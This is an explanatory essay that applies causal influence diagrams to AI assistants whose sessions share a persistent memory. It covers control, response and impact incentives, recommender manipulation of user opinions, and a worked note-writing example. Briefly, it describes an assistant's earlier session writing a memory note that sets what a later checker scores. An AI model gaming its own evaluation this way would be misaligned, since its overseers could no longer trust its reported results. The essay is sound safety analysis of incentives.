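# Modeling AI sessions linked by persistent memory as multi-decision causal influence diagrams

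## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives they reveal

Some AI assistants keep a persistent memory, a store of notes that outlasts any one conversation. In each session (one run of the system, with its own context), the assistant's only record of earlier sessions is what it reads in the store. Suppose an assistant spends a session repairing a company's billing software and writes the note "The payment tests are unreliable, skip them" before the session ends. In the next session, the assistant reads the note and skips the tests. An engineer who finds the note might ask whether the assistant wrote it for its effect on the next session or whether that effect was incidental.

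A causal influence diagram makes this sort of question exact by representing a decision problem as a graph. Its nodes are the things that can vary, including the decision and the score that the decision-maker tries to raise, and its arrows show causal influence. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where people have used them since the 1970s to make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead used them to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has made it good at raising a given score. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extended the theory, notably to side effects. The analysis requires knowing the causal structure of the situation and assumes that the system is good at getting what its score rewards, but it doesn't require access to the system's inner workings.

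### Causal models

Each diagram is based on a structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. All the randomness comes from background variables, which are independent of one another. Every other variable is a fixed function of its own background variable and some of the other variables. An arrow from A to B means that the function for B takes A as an input. The arrows cannot form a cycle.

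In Carey's example, a sprinkler is on with probability 0.5. Nine lawns in ten are healthy only if the sprinkler is on, and one in ten is healthy only if it is off. An *intervention* replaces the function for one variable with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Forcing the sprinkler on gives healthy grass with probability 0.9. Forcing the grass to be healthy, by laying new turf, leaves the sprinkler on with probability 0.5, because the grass has no effect on the sprinkler. But someone who merely sees healthy grass should conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9.

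A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. To calculate it, we update the background variables on the facts, then intervene and recompute. Suppose the grass is healthy and we want the probability that it would be healthy with the sprinkler forced on. Given the facts, the probability that this lawn needs water is 0.9, so the answer is 0.9. In a different model, eight lawns in ten need water, one is healthy whatever happens and one never is. Every experiment on the sprinkler gives the same results as before, but the counterfactual answer is now 1, since any lawn that is healthy at all would be healthy with water. (Carey's own figures for the alternative model, 90, 5 and 5 percent, don't quite reproduce the experimental results of the original; 80, 10 and 10 do.) The definitions of incentives rest on counterfactuals, so they need the functions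 and not just the probabilities.

### Decisions and utilities

A causal influence diagram has three types of node. A chance node is an ordinary variable with its own function. A decision node has no function until an agent supplies one. A utility node holds a number that the agent wants to be high, and by convention no arrows leave it. The full model behind the diagram is a *structural causal influence model*, which includes the background variables and the functions for every node except the decision nodes.

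Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what the agent can observe when it decides. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water the lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. Both observations have information links to the sprinkler decision. The weather has no such link, although it affects both the forecast and the grass. A decision rule is a function, possibly random, from the observations to a choice, such as "water if the forecast is sunny". A policy consists of one decision rule for each of the agent's decisions. Specifying a policy completes the model, making it an ordinary causal model from which one can compute the expected utility. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

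If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximizes the expected value of their *sum*. Drawing both today's clicks and tomorrow's clicks as utility nodes of a recommendation algorithm therefore assumes that the algorithm will give up some clicks today for more clicks tomorrow. If training rewards only today's clicks, tomorrow's clicks should be a chance node, no matter how much the company cares about them.

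### The control incentive

The standard illustration is a content recommender. An algorithm chooses which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because some are more tempting than others, and indirectly, because they may shift the user's opinions, which also affect clicks. The designers want the algorithm to choose posts that suit the user without turning the user into someone who clicks more predictably.

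An example with invented numbers makes the definitions easier to check. The recommender chooses between plain and polarizing posts for a user whose opinions are initially moderate. Plain posts leave the opinions moderate, and polarizing posts harden them. The table gives the clicks from two users, Ana and Ben, for all four combinations of post type and resulting opinion, including the two that occur only under an intervention.

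| Posts shown | Opinions when clicking | Ana's clicks | Ben's clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Plain | Hardened | 5 | 4 |
| Polarizing | Moderate | 3 | 7 |
| Polarizing | Hardened | 7 | 7 |

Polarizing posts are optimal for both users because they get seven clicks instead of four, and both users end up with hardened opinions. But Ana would have clicked less if her opinions had been moderate, while Ben would have clicked just as much.

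A *nested counterfactual* captures the difference. O(plain) denotes the opinions the user would have had after plain posts, and U(O(plain)) denotes the number of clicks if the recommender shows the posts it actually shows but the user's opinions are O(plain). The alternative decision then affects clicks only through opinions. For Ana, U(O(plain)) is 3, the number of clicks she would make on polarizing posts if her opinions were moderate. For Ben it is 7, the same as his actual number.

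In general, a decision has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, or a control incentive for short, if every optimal policy meets the following condition. In some situation that can arise, there is an alternative decision d for which

E[U(X(d)) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

Here X(d) is the value X would have had under d. This wording follows Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an early version of the theory; the 2021 paper instead defines the incentive for one particular set of observations. Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it in all other ways. There is a control incentive on X if the first copy affects utility, as it does with Ana but not with Ben.

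A control incentive on X is possible only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. One such path runs from posts through the user's new opinions to clicks. No such path runs through the opinions the user held beforehand, because the posts come too late to change them. The algorithm might well get more clicks if it could rewrite those earlier opinions, but that potential gain is a separate concept, the *value of control*, which measures how much an agent would gain from setting a variable at will. In Carey's example, an agent bets on an unseen coin and wins a prize of 1 for a right guess. Control over the coin would be worth 0.5, since it would raise the expected prize from 0.5 to 1, but there is no control incentive because the guess cannot affect the coin.

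The relevant path for the assistant's note would run from the write, through what the memory store holds afterwards, to a score that counts as the utility of that write.

The definition is broader than its name suggests, because its "≠" requires only a difference, not a gain. Suppose Cora clicks on four plain posts whatever her opinions are, on nine polarizing posts while she is moderate, and on seven once they have hardened her. Polarizing posts are still optimal, and there is a control incentive on Cora's opinions, even though hardening them loses the recommender two clicks. Nobody would say the recommender showed those posts in order to harden Cora.

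Definitions of intent come closer to that everyday sense, and Carey compares two of them. Under the first, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends to influence X if a worse policy would do as well as the chosen one once the effect on X was guaranteed. Under the second, which Carey adds, the agent intends to influence X if the chosen policy would do as badly as the worse one without that effect. The two definitions give different results in Ana's case. Plain posts with hardened opinions would bring only five clicks, short of seven, so there is no intent to influence Ana's opinions under the original definition. Polarizing posts with moderate opinions would bring three, fewer than the four from plain posts, so there is intent under Carey's. In Cora's case, there is no intent under either definition. All three concepts share the same graphical test, so the graph does not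 help in choosing between them. A finding that an assistant has a control incentive on its memory is therefore weaker than a finding that it wrote the note for the sake of the effect.

### Influence without a control incentive

Ben's opinions harden as surely as Ana's do, even though there is no control incentive in his case. Changing the recommender's score to remove such an incentive may therefore not stop opinions from hardening. Everitt and colleagues propose to reward the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Carey's version rewards it for the clicks that the user would give after seeing only posts that change nobody's mind. Both changes remove the arrow from the new opinions to the score, which was part of the only path that made a control incentive on those opinions possible.

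With the numbers above, Ana's new scores are 4 for plain posts and 3 for polarizing ones, so the recommender switches to plain posts, which leave her opinions unchanged. Ben's scores are 4 for plain posts and 7 for polarizing ones, so the recommender keeps showing him polarizing posts and his opinions keep hardening.

The remedy works only if the predicted clicks leave out the effect of earlier posts, which Everitt and colleagues suggest achieving with a model that learns from posts offered one at a time. Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it, since an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions.

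To cover cases like Ben's, Carey introduces the *impact incentive*. The modeler chooses a baseline policy, a measure of distance between values of X, and a threshold above zero. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X further than the threshold from where the baseline policy would have left it, for at least some setting of the background variables. The shift doesn't have to help the score. If the baseline is "always show plain posts", there is an impact incentive on Ben's opinions under both the old score and the new one, but on Ana's only under the old score. If the baseline is "always show polarizing posts" instead, the old score gives no impact incentive for either user.

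The graphical test asks for less than a path through X. An impact incentive on X is possible if the decision has a directed path to X and a directed path to some utility node, and the two may be quite separate. The path to utility has to be there because a decision that affects no utility leaves every policy optimal, including the baseline. (As printed, Carey's definition applies only to variables that the decision *cannot* affect. That must be a slip, since the theorem about the graphical test requires the opposite.)

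One can also add an impact measure that penalizes the recommender for any distance between the user's opinions and a baseline. Because this penalty depends on the opinions and is part of the utility, the graph now has a path from posts through opinions to utility, and a control incentive on opinions becomes possible again. The algorithm now has an incentive to keep the opinions near the baseline. Carey thinks this is appropriate when the designers know what state they want to protect, for instance if they want the recommender to counteract extremist content from other sources. If they object only to manipulation and are content for users to change their minds in other ways, the altered click score is the better choice.

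Carey gives another, more troubling example, suggested by Paul Christiano, in which the same Q-learning program can be drawn in two ways. In Q-learning, a program learns to estimate the reward to expect from each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The first diagram treats the whole program as an agent whose utility is the reward. The action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so a control incentive on the next state is possible. The second diagram includes only the part that picks the action, with the estimate as its utility. Because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action, there is no path to the utility through the next state, and the effect on that state counts as a side effect. Yet the program's influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward as before. Any claim that a system lacks a control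 incentive therefore depends on what is drawn as the agent and what is drawn as its utility, and that choice is far from obvious for an assistant whose sessions share a memory.

### Observations and the response incentive

The engineer might also ask whether the session that read the note had good reason to act on it. Answering this requires a way to tell useful observations from useless ones.

An observation is *material* if removing its information link lowers the best attainable expected utility. For a variable the agent does not observe, the *value of information* is the increase in the best attainable expected utility when that link is added. In the coin bet, seeing the coin beforehand has a value of information of 0.5.

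The graph alone often shows that an observation is useless, by a rule called *d-separation*. The rule identifies which variables carry no further information about each other once certain others are known. Information can travel along a path with or against the arrows. A known variable B blocks a path that runs straight through it (A → B → C) or forks at it (A ← B → C). If two arrows meet head to head at B (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless B, or something B affects, is known. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked.

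An observation is *nonrequisite* if it is d-separated from every utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations. Mr Jones can ignore the newspaper because both paths from it to the grass are blocked. The first runs through the sprinkler decision, which is known and so blocks the path. The second runs from the newspaper to the sprinkler decision, back to the forecast, back to the weather and on to the grass. Arrows meet head to head at the sprinkler decision, so knowing the decision opens the path there, but the forecast is also known and blocks it. The forecast itself cannot be ruled out in this way, because it connects to the grass through the weather, which Mr Jones does not observe.

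The response incentive extends the idea to variables further upstream. A policy responds to X if some intervention on X would change the decision, for some setting of the background variables. A response incentive on X exists if every optimal policy responds to X. Everitt and colleagues describe these interventions as coming after the agent has settled on its policy, so the agent can react to them only as that policy already specifies.

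The graphical test for a response incentive starts by deleting all nonrequisite information links, which leaves the *minimal reduction* of the graph. A response incentive on X is possible only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects the grade. Gender affects nothing, so its link to the prediction is deleted. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so there can be a response incentive on race even though the predictor never observes it.

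In the recommender example, whether there is a response incentive depends on how the algorithm is scored. Suppose that half of all users are like Ana and half like Ben, and that the algorithm sees a profile showing which kind each user is. If the score counts actual clicks, polarizing posts bring seven from every user, so the profile is immaterial and there is no response incentive. If the score counts the clicks that users would give with their original opinions, the best the algorithm can do without the profile is to show everyone polarizing posts, for an average of (3 + 7)/2 = 5. With the profile, it can show plain posts to users like Ana and polarizing posts to users like Ben, for an average of (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5. The profile is now material, with a value of 0.5, and there is a response incentive on both the profile and the tastes behind it.

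### What the graph alone can settle

Under actual clicks, the graph of this last example passes the test for a response incentive, because the users' tastes affect both the profile and the clicks. However, there is no such incentive. Similarly, a graph that covers both users has a path from posts through opinions to clicks, but in Ben's case there is no control incentive on opinions. Both results are consistent with the theory. A graphical test can rule an incentive out, but when it doesn't, it shows only that some choice of functions and probabilities that fits the graph would produce the incentive.

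The proof for the control incentive shows the asymmetry. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X(d) equals X. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, then changing X doesn't change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, whatever the functions are, so the incentive is absent. For the converse, suppose that there is a path from the decision through X to a utility node. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The only optimal choice is 1, which yields a utility of 1. Replacing X with the value it would have had under the choice 0 makes every later variable on the path 0, including the utility. So at least one model with this graph has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved this sort of two-way result for materiality and the response incentive as well,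 and Carey did so for the impact incentive, so no other criterion based on the graph alone could correctly rule out more.

It is an open question how often an incentive is actually present when the graph permits it. Variables that are not d-separated are statistically dependent in almost all models with the same graph, and Carey suspects that a similar result may hold for incentives. Even that result would not show how strong an incentive is, because strength depends on the model's numerical values. For example, a recommender that gains a thousandth of a click from shifting someone's opinions has the same graph as one that gains a thousand clicks.

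Graphical tests are therefore most useful to people who know which variables affect which but have no reliable numbers. Designers of AI systems are often in that position, since many of the arrows follow from their own choices about what the system can read and what it is rewarded for. However, an assistant that writes to its memory in every session makes many decisions. Carey proves that the tests for response, control and impact incentives can still rule out an incentive at any one decision if we treat the others as chance nodes. The proofs that no better graphical test exists for these three incentives cover only single-decision diagrams.

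## Drawing sessions and a memory store as a diagram

The assistant that repaired the billing software made one decision about the repair and another about the note. The next session then made decisions of its own with the note in its context. A diagram of the two sessions needs a node for each of these decisions and for whatever connects them. Five steps produce one:

1. List the sessions in order, with the score that each of them earns.
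2. Give each session two decision nodes. One is its memory write (W1, W2 and so on), the choice of what to put in the store. The other covers everything else the session does (A1, A2 and so on).
3. After each session, add a chance node for the memory state (M1, M2 and so on), which is what the store then holds.
4. Before each later session, add a chance node for the text from the store that actually reaches its context (C2, C3 and so on).
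5. Draw the information links. Each decision gets an arrow from everything the session can see at that moment, and from nothing else.

The note's path from the first session to the second is then W1 → M1 → C2 → A2. The scores become utility nodes, but these steps don't specify which score a given write is meant to increase.

The second step separates the memory write from the session's other actions because the two usually depend on different things. The assistant chooses its repair before it knows whether the tests pass, and it writes the note afterwards. A single node for both would need an arrow to the test results and another back from them, which would create a cycle. Separate nodes also make it possible to analyze the note alone. With a combined node, an upstream variable that changes the decision might be changing only the repair.

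Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, has precedents for treating memory writes as actions. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, the learner has a few bits of memory that form part of its input, and some of its actions change one of those bits. *The act of remembering* (2020) covers policies that choose both what to do and what to remember.

### What persists and what reaches the context

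Recent descriptions of memory systems support keeping the fourth step rather than drawing an arrow straight from the memory state to the next session's decisions. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the state that survives a session from the part of it that the system puts into the model's context. The system adds some of this content by default, and some only after a search or when the model opens a file. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and adds that some systems retrieve from memory only once, at the start of a task.

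According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the documentation for the coding assistant Claude Code, the assistant keeps an index of its notes and a separate file for each note. At the start of a session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first, and none of the separate files. Suppose the warning about the payment tests ends up on line 230. Claude Code accepts the write but returns an error with an instruction to shorten the index. If the model doesn't shorten it, M1 contains the warning and C2 does not. In a diagram without C2, the warning would seem to have reached the next session.

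The model opens the separate files when it needs them, so session 2's choice to open a file should have its own decision node, with a link from C2. The file's contents are then a further observation for A2. Claude Code also reads and writes notes throughout a session, so a single write node per session is a simplification, but a harmless one if nothing important happens between the first write and the last.

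The loaded text may also include material that is not in the store. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that assesses new connections to a power grid and inserts records of completed studies into the model's prompt. The model was presenting these records as authoritative historical studies, so the system now adds a caveat that they come from earlier simulations in the current session.

Text that reaches the context may still have no effect. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 recorded runs of a software agent with three memory systems. Most of the entries that reached the agent were irrelevant to its task, and the agent left 51 to 80 percent of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. A language model judged relevance and use from the records and the correct solutions. Nobody reran the tasks with single entries removed, so the figures measure only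 apparent use. The arrow from C2 to A2 still belongs in the diagram because it shows only what session 2 can observe, whether or not the agent uses it.

Keeping M1 and C2 separate also helps to locate faults. *Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) treats keeping the store correct and deciding which entries may influence a given answer as two separate problems. An outdated entry is a fault in M1, while a correct entry retrieved for the wrong question is a fault in C2. If the store is short and the system always loads all of it unchanged, C2 equals M1 and one node is enough.

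### Limited-memory influence diagrams

Traditional influence diagrams assume *no forgetting*, meaning that at every decision the agent remembers its earlier decisions and everything it observed when it made them. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) explain in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* that, under this convention, a decision may depend on those earlier variables even if no arrow shows it. The assumption suits a person who places two bets in one afternoon, but not an assistant whose next session starts with an empty context.

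Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped the assumption when they introduced the *limited-memory influence diagram* in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001). In such a diagram, the arrows into a decision come from exactly those variables whose values the decision-maker knows and takes into account, so anything it remembers needs an arrow.

Their example is a pig breeder who sells a pig after four months, for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet gives the pig an imperfect test for the disease, and the breeder can then pay 100 kroner for treatment. A breeder who keeps records should treat in the second month only if both tests so far were positive, and in the third if the latest test was positive or both earlier ones were. This policy has an expected value of 729 kroner. A breeder who keeps no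 records knows only the latest result, and should skip treatment in the first month and afterwards treat whenever the current test is positive, for an expected value of 727 kroner.

Forgetting costs the breeder only two kroner because there is a fresh test every month. The loss can be far larger when the later decision-maker has no fresh observation, as is often the case in an assistant's sessions. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that an agent with thousands of stored critiques of its own work still runs the same generator in every session. Unless the developer retrains the model in between, any information session 2 has about session 1 must come from the store, files, the user or some other part of the world.

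Within a session, it is usually reasonable to assume that the assistant forgets nothing. If it writes its note last, W1 should have links from A1, from everything A1 could depend on, and from anything the assistant has observed since A1. Lauritzen and Nilsson intended their diagrams for both forgetful individuals and teams with patchy communication, so drawing one does not establish whether the sessions count as a single agent.

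### How the store changes between sessions

If each write replaces the whole store, M2 has an arrow from W2 but not from M1. Session 1's note then survives only if session 2 copies it, via M1 → C2 → W2 → M2. If each write adds to the store, as in *Grid-Mind*, M2 also has an arrow from M1, and the note survives whatever session 2 does.

Many real stores lie somewhere in between. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, stresses that a well-designed update summarizes, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes, rather than just adding to a list. A Claude Code user can also edit or delete any note. To represent this, a diagram needs a node for the user's edits with an arrow into the memory state.

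A small store forces the writer to choose which notes to keep, often before anyone knows the next task. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions*, give the example of an agent that hears "We can move it to Friday" and has space for either the new date or a link to the person who can approve the change. The next task is then a chance node with arrows to A2 and to session 2's score but none to W1. If the first session has a hint about that task, the hint is a separate node with an arrow to W1. In one of their simulations, the right record to keep depended on both the stage of the work and the follow-up task. When the writer had hints about both, the expected success rate was 67.6 percent. With only one hint, it was 50 percent, no better than always keeping the latest record. So a missing arrow into a write can make the write look less useful than it is.

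Summarizers and retrievers can be either chance nodes or decisions. Many systems follow fixed rules, such as summarizing after a set number of turns or fetching the entries most similar to the request. A chance node represents these rules well because its function can be as complicated or random as necessary. In other systems, the language model calls tools to store, search or delete entries. Each call is then a decision of the session that makes it, whether the model is following a prompt or was specially trained to manage memory.

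A separate language model that condenses the notes between sessions is harder to classify. It should be a decision node if it chooses its summaries to raise some score, and a chance node if it would summarize the same way whatever happened to the scores. Even a summarizer that isn't trying to raise a score can lose important instructions. In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first round of summarizing but disappear by the third. If M1 goes through several rounds before anyone reads it, each round that might lose something can have its own node.

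### Lasting effects outside the store

A session can leave traces without writing a note. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents keep drafts, terminal state and working files outside the prompt so that they can resume where they left off. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *artifact* for an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier, as the folded corner of a page does for a reader. In one experiment, programs learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Nobody had designed them to use a path as memory, but a program with 16 adjustable numbers per action that could see the shortest path on the ground earned more reward than one with 64 that could not.

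A lasting effect therefore needs a node if a session's decisions influence it and it influences a later session's observations or score. The repaired billing code meets both conditions. The user's opinions may meet them too. If the first session convinced the user that the payment tests are worthless, the user may open the next session by asking the assistant to skip them. The diagram then needs a path from A1 through the user's opinions and the new request to A2. Without that path, the modeler would attribute to the note a decision that the user's request caused. The modeler can leave out effects that don't influence any later session's observations or score, unless the modeler wants to know whether there is an impact incentive on them.

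### The running example

The smallest useful case has two sessions and one fact, F. Suppose session 1 finds out whether the payment tests are reliable, and session 2 has to decide whether to skip them. F is 1 if the tests are unreliable and 0 if they are reliable, each with probability 1/2.

| Node | Type | Arrows from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Chance | None | 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5 |
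| W1 | Decision | F | 1 (leave a warning) or 0 (leave none) |
| M1 | Chance | W1 | Equal to W1 |
| U1 | Utility | W1 | −0.2 if W1 = 1, otherwise 0 |
| A2 | Decision | M1 | 1 (skip the tests) or 0 (run them) |
| U2 | Utility | F and A2 | 1 if A2 = F, otherwise 0 |

The six arrows are F → W1, F → U2, W1 → M1, W1 → U1, M1 → A2 and A2 → U2. Writing subtracts s = 0.2 from U1, which stands for the time and effort that session 1 could have spent on its own task. The example leaves out A1 because session 1's other actions don't matter here, and C2 because session 2 sees the whole store.

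If session 1 writes 1 exactly when F is 1, and session 2 answers with whatever it reads, session 2 always scores 1. Session 1 loses 0.2 half the time, or 0.1 on average. If session 1 always writes 0, it loses nothing, but session 2 can only guess, so its expected score is 0.5.

The model does not specify what a 1 in the store means. Session 1 could instead write 1 when the tests are *reliable*, provided that session 2 answers with the opposite of what it reads. A 0 would then mean that the tests are unreliable. The expected scores are the same under both codes, but if the two sessions use different codes, session 2 is always wrong.

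*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) analyzes the same structure without the memory node and the writing cost. The first decision is made knowing the result of a coin flip, the second is made knowing only the first decision, and the reward is 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The best expected reward is 1 with the link between the decisions and 0.5 without it. The paper uses this graph because none of the existing graphical tests could determine whether the second decision might require knowledge of the first.

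### Notes that inform and notes that change the situation

In the running example, the note does not affect whether the tests are reliable. It matters only because it carries an observation that session 2 would otherwise lack. Other notes change the situation the later session faces.

Suppose we replace the arrow F → U2 with M1 → U2, so that session 2 scores 1 if its answer equals M1. This could happen if the store held the expected results that an automatic checker uses to mark session 2's work. Session 1 can now write 0 every time without penalty, and session 2 scores 1 by always answering 0. No information about F passes between the sessions, and session 2 needs none, because what session 1 writes determines which answer scores 1.

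One can tell the two kinds of note apart in a graph by deleting every arrow that leads from the memory, or from the text loaded from it, into a later decision. If the memory still has a directed path to a score, the note does more than inform later decisions. The altered example still has such a path, M1 → U2, and the original does not. Stored programs are usually like the altered example. Du cites Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves its working routines as runnable code. If a later session runs one of these routines, the contents of the store affect what happens in the game as well as what the session decides.

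If session 2 could observe F directly, a note that only informs would be worthless, and session 1 would have no reason to spend effort on it. A note that changes the situation can still have an effect even if the later session knows everything. Some writes do both. For example, a settings file that switches off the payment tests stops them from running, and any session that reads the file also learns that an earlier session distrusted the tests.

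### Common drawing errors

Most mistakes leave a visible sign in the graph or in the numbers. The table gives the sign for each, using the running example.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| An arrow from F to A2, as though session 2 remembered the fact | Session 2 can always score 1 without a note, and the link from M1 to A2 becomes nonrequisite |
| No arrow from F to W1 | Session 2's expected score is 0.5 whatever session 1 writes |
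| An arrow from W1 to A2 in place of the one from M1 | M1 has no path to any score, which seems to rule out a control incentive on the memory |
| An extra arrow from M1 to U2, because the note "helps" session 2 | The store still affects the score after the deletion of M1 → A2, when nobody reads it |
| A single memory node for all sessions | The arrows form a cycle from the memory to a session and back |
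| An arrow from U1 to a memory state, because the store records how session 1 went | An arrow leaves a utility node |

The last error is easy to make when an assistant saves the user's ratings. Drawing the rating as a chance node, with one arrow to the utility node and another to the memory state, fixes it.

A route missing from the diagram is harder to spot, because the graph can look correct without it, so finding it takes an experiment. In *Jacobian-Causal Memory Control for Persistent Memory in Language Model Systems*, Danig (2026) proposes running a model with and without a given memory, keeping everything else the same, including the random draws, and comparing the outputs. Danig reports no measurements, but the comparison is simple to try on the billing assistant. If session 2 skips the payment tests even when the note is missing from its context, session 1 may have had no effect on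 the decision, or it may have influenced the decision through the code or the user.

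## Defining an incentive when there are several decisions

Session 1 has a reason to warn session 2 about the payment tests only if session 2 will act on the warning. If session 2 runs the tests whatever it reads, the warning makes no difference. The single-decision definition of a control incentive therefore cannot be applied to the memory write until someone specifies session 2's decision rule.

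Carey illustrates the problem with a combination lock. An agent sets two dials in turn, each to a digit from 0 to 9, and gets a utility of 1 if both are at 9 and 0 otherwise. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it should also set the second to 9, and its utility would fall from 1 to 0 if the second dial took the position another choice would have given it. The second decision then has a control incentive on the position of the second dial. If the agent sets the first dial to 8, its utility is 0 whatever it does next, so the second decision has no such incentive. The two cases have the same graph and functions and differ only in the rule at the first decision.

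Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply single-decision definitions to problems like this. One is to treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. One of the assistant's options would then be "leave a warning when the tests are unreliable, and skip the tests after a warning". This works only if all the decisions belong to one agent, and the modeler can no longer tell whether an incentive belongs to the write or to the later decision that reads it. The other way is to hold the rules at all the other decisions fixed. This keeps the write separate, but the modeler has to choose which rules to fix, and the lock example shows how much can depend on that choice.

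### Four kinds of incentive

Carey's definition takes the second approach and considers many policies instead of one. It works for control, response and impact incentives alike:

1. Choose the decision to examine, such as W1, and the incentive to look for.
2. Choose a policy, which supplies a rule for every decision.
3. Keep the rules at all the *other* decisions, which turns those decisions into chance nodes. Discard the rule at the decision under examination.
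4. Check whether the single-decision problem that remains has the incentive.
5. Repeat for other policies, and note which of them give the incentive.

The incentive can then hold in four senses, depending on which policies give it:

- It is *A-pre-optimal* if every policy gives it.
- It is *A-optimal* if every optimal policy gives it.
- It is *E-optimal* if at least one optimal policy gives it.
- It is *E-pre-optimal* if at least one policy gives it.

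The A stands for "all" and the E for "exists". Carey compares the two optimal notions to a distinction in the logic of games, between statements that hold in every Nash equilibrium and statements that hold in at least one. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.)

Step 3 discards the rule at the decision under examination, so in step 4 we always work out what would be optimal there, given the rules elsewhere. When we test W1 for a pre-optimal incentive, session 2 may therefore follow any rule, however bad, but we still assume that session 1 chooses optimally given that rule.

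Each sense in the list implies the next. If every policy gives the incentive, then every optimal policy does. If every optimal policy gives it, then at least one does, provided that an optimal policy exists, which is guaranteed when there are finitely many options. If at least one optimal policy gives it, then at least one policy does.

The converses of these implications are all false. The only optimal way to open the lock sets the first dial to 9, so the control incentive at the second dial is A-optimal. It is not A-pre-optimal, because some policies set the first dial to 8. If the first decision also includes the option of breaking the door down, for a utility of 2 whatever the second dial shows, every optimal policy does so and the second dial no longer affects utility. The incentive is then still E-pre-optimal, since a policy that sets the first dial to 9 produces it, but it is no longer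 E-optimal. In the running example, an incentive is E-optimal but not A-optimal when notes carry a large utility penalty.

### When a note is cheap

In the running example, session 2 scores 1 if it skips the tests when they are unreliable (F = 1) or runs them when they are reliable (F = 0). Writing a 1 lowers session 1's score by s. Suppose both decisions aim to maximize the total U1 + U2. The write then has a *spanning utility*, one that includes a later session's score.

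Session 2 can follow the note (skip after a 1, run after a 0), reverse it, or ignore it and always do the same thing. The table gives the expected total for each pair of rules, first with s = 0.2 and then with s = 1.2.

| Session 1's rule | Session 2 follows | Session 2 reverses | Session 2 ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Write 1 only if F = 1 | 0.9 / 0.4 | −0.1 / −0.6 | 0.4 / −0.1 |
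| Write 1 only if F = 0 | −0.1 / −0.6 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.4 / −0.1 |
| Always write 1 | 0.3 / −0.7 | 0.3 / −0.7 | 0.3 / −0.7 |

With s = 0.2, the best total is 0.9, and two policies reach it, one for each code the sessions might share. Random rules do no better. To find out whether the write has a control incentive on M1, we have to test it against session 2's rule from each policy.

If session 2 follows the note, session 1's best response is to write 1 only if F = 1. When F = 1, session 1 writes 1, session 2 skips the tests, and the total is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The nested counterfactual U(M1(0)) is the total if session 1 still wrote 1 and lost 0.2 for doing so, but the store held what it would have held if session 1 had written 0. Session 2 would then run the unreliable tests and score 0, for a total of −0.2. Since this differs from 0.8, there is a control incentive on M1.

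The rule that reverses the note gives the same numbers with the two values of F swapped. The incentive is therefore present under both optimal policies, which makes it A-optimal.

It is not A-pre-optimal. If session 2 ignores the store and always runs the tests, session 1 should always write 0 to avoid the cost. The total is then 0 when F is 1 and 1 when F is 0, whether the store holds 0 or 1. The two sides of the definition are equal in every situation, so there is no incentive.

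Two probabilities describe any rule session 2 might follow, including a random one. Let r1 be the probability that session 2 skips the tests after reading a 1, and r0 the probability that it skips them after reading a 0. Changing the store from 0 to 1 raises session 2's expected score by r1 − r0 when F is 1 and lowers it by the same amount when F is 0. So the control incentive on M1 is present whenever r1 and r0 differ. But when F is 1, session 1 gains by writing a 1 only if r1 − r0 is greater than s, the penalty for writing a note. If a warning makes session 2 only 10 percentage points more likely to skip the tests, the incentive exists, but with a penalty of 0.2, session 1 does better not to write the note.

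These calculations hold session 2's rule fixed when the store's contents change. Everitt and colleagues question this assumption, because policies adapt and most incentives depend on a hypothetical change to the environment. Suppose a fault made the store hold the opposite of whatever session 1 wrote. If session 2 kept following the note, it would always be wrong, and the expected total would fall from 0.9 to −0.1. If it learned of the fault and began reversing the note, the total would return to 0.9. Assuming a fixed rule is reasonable when a note unexpectedly fails to save one evening, but not when the change is permanent and later training can take it into account.

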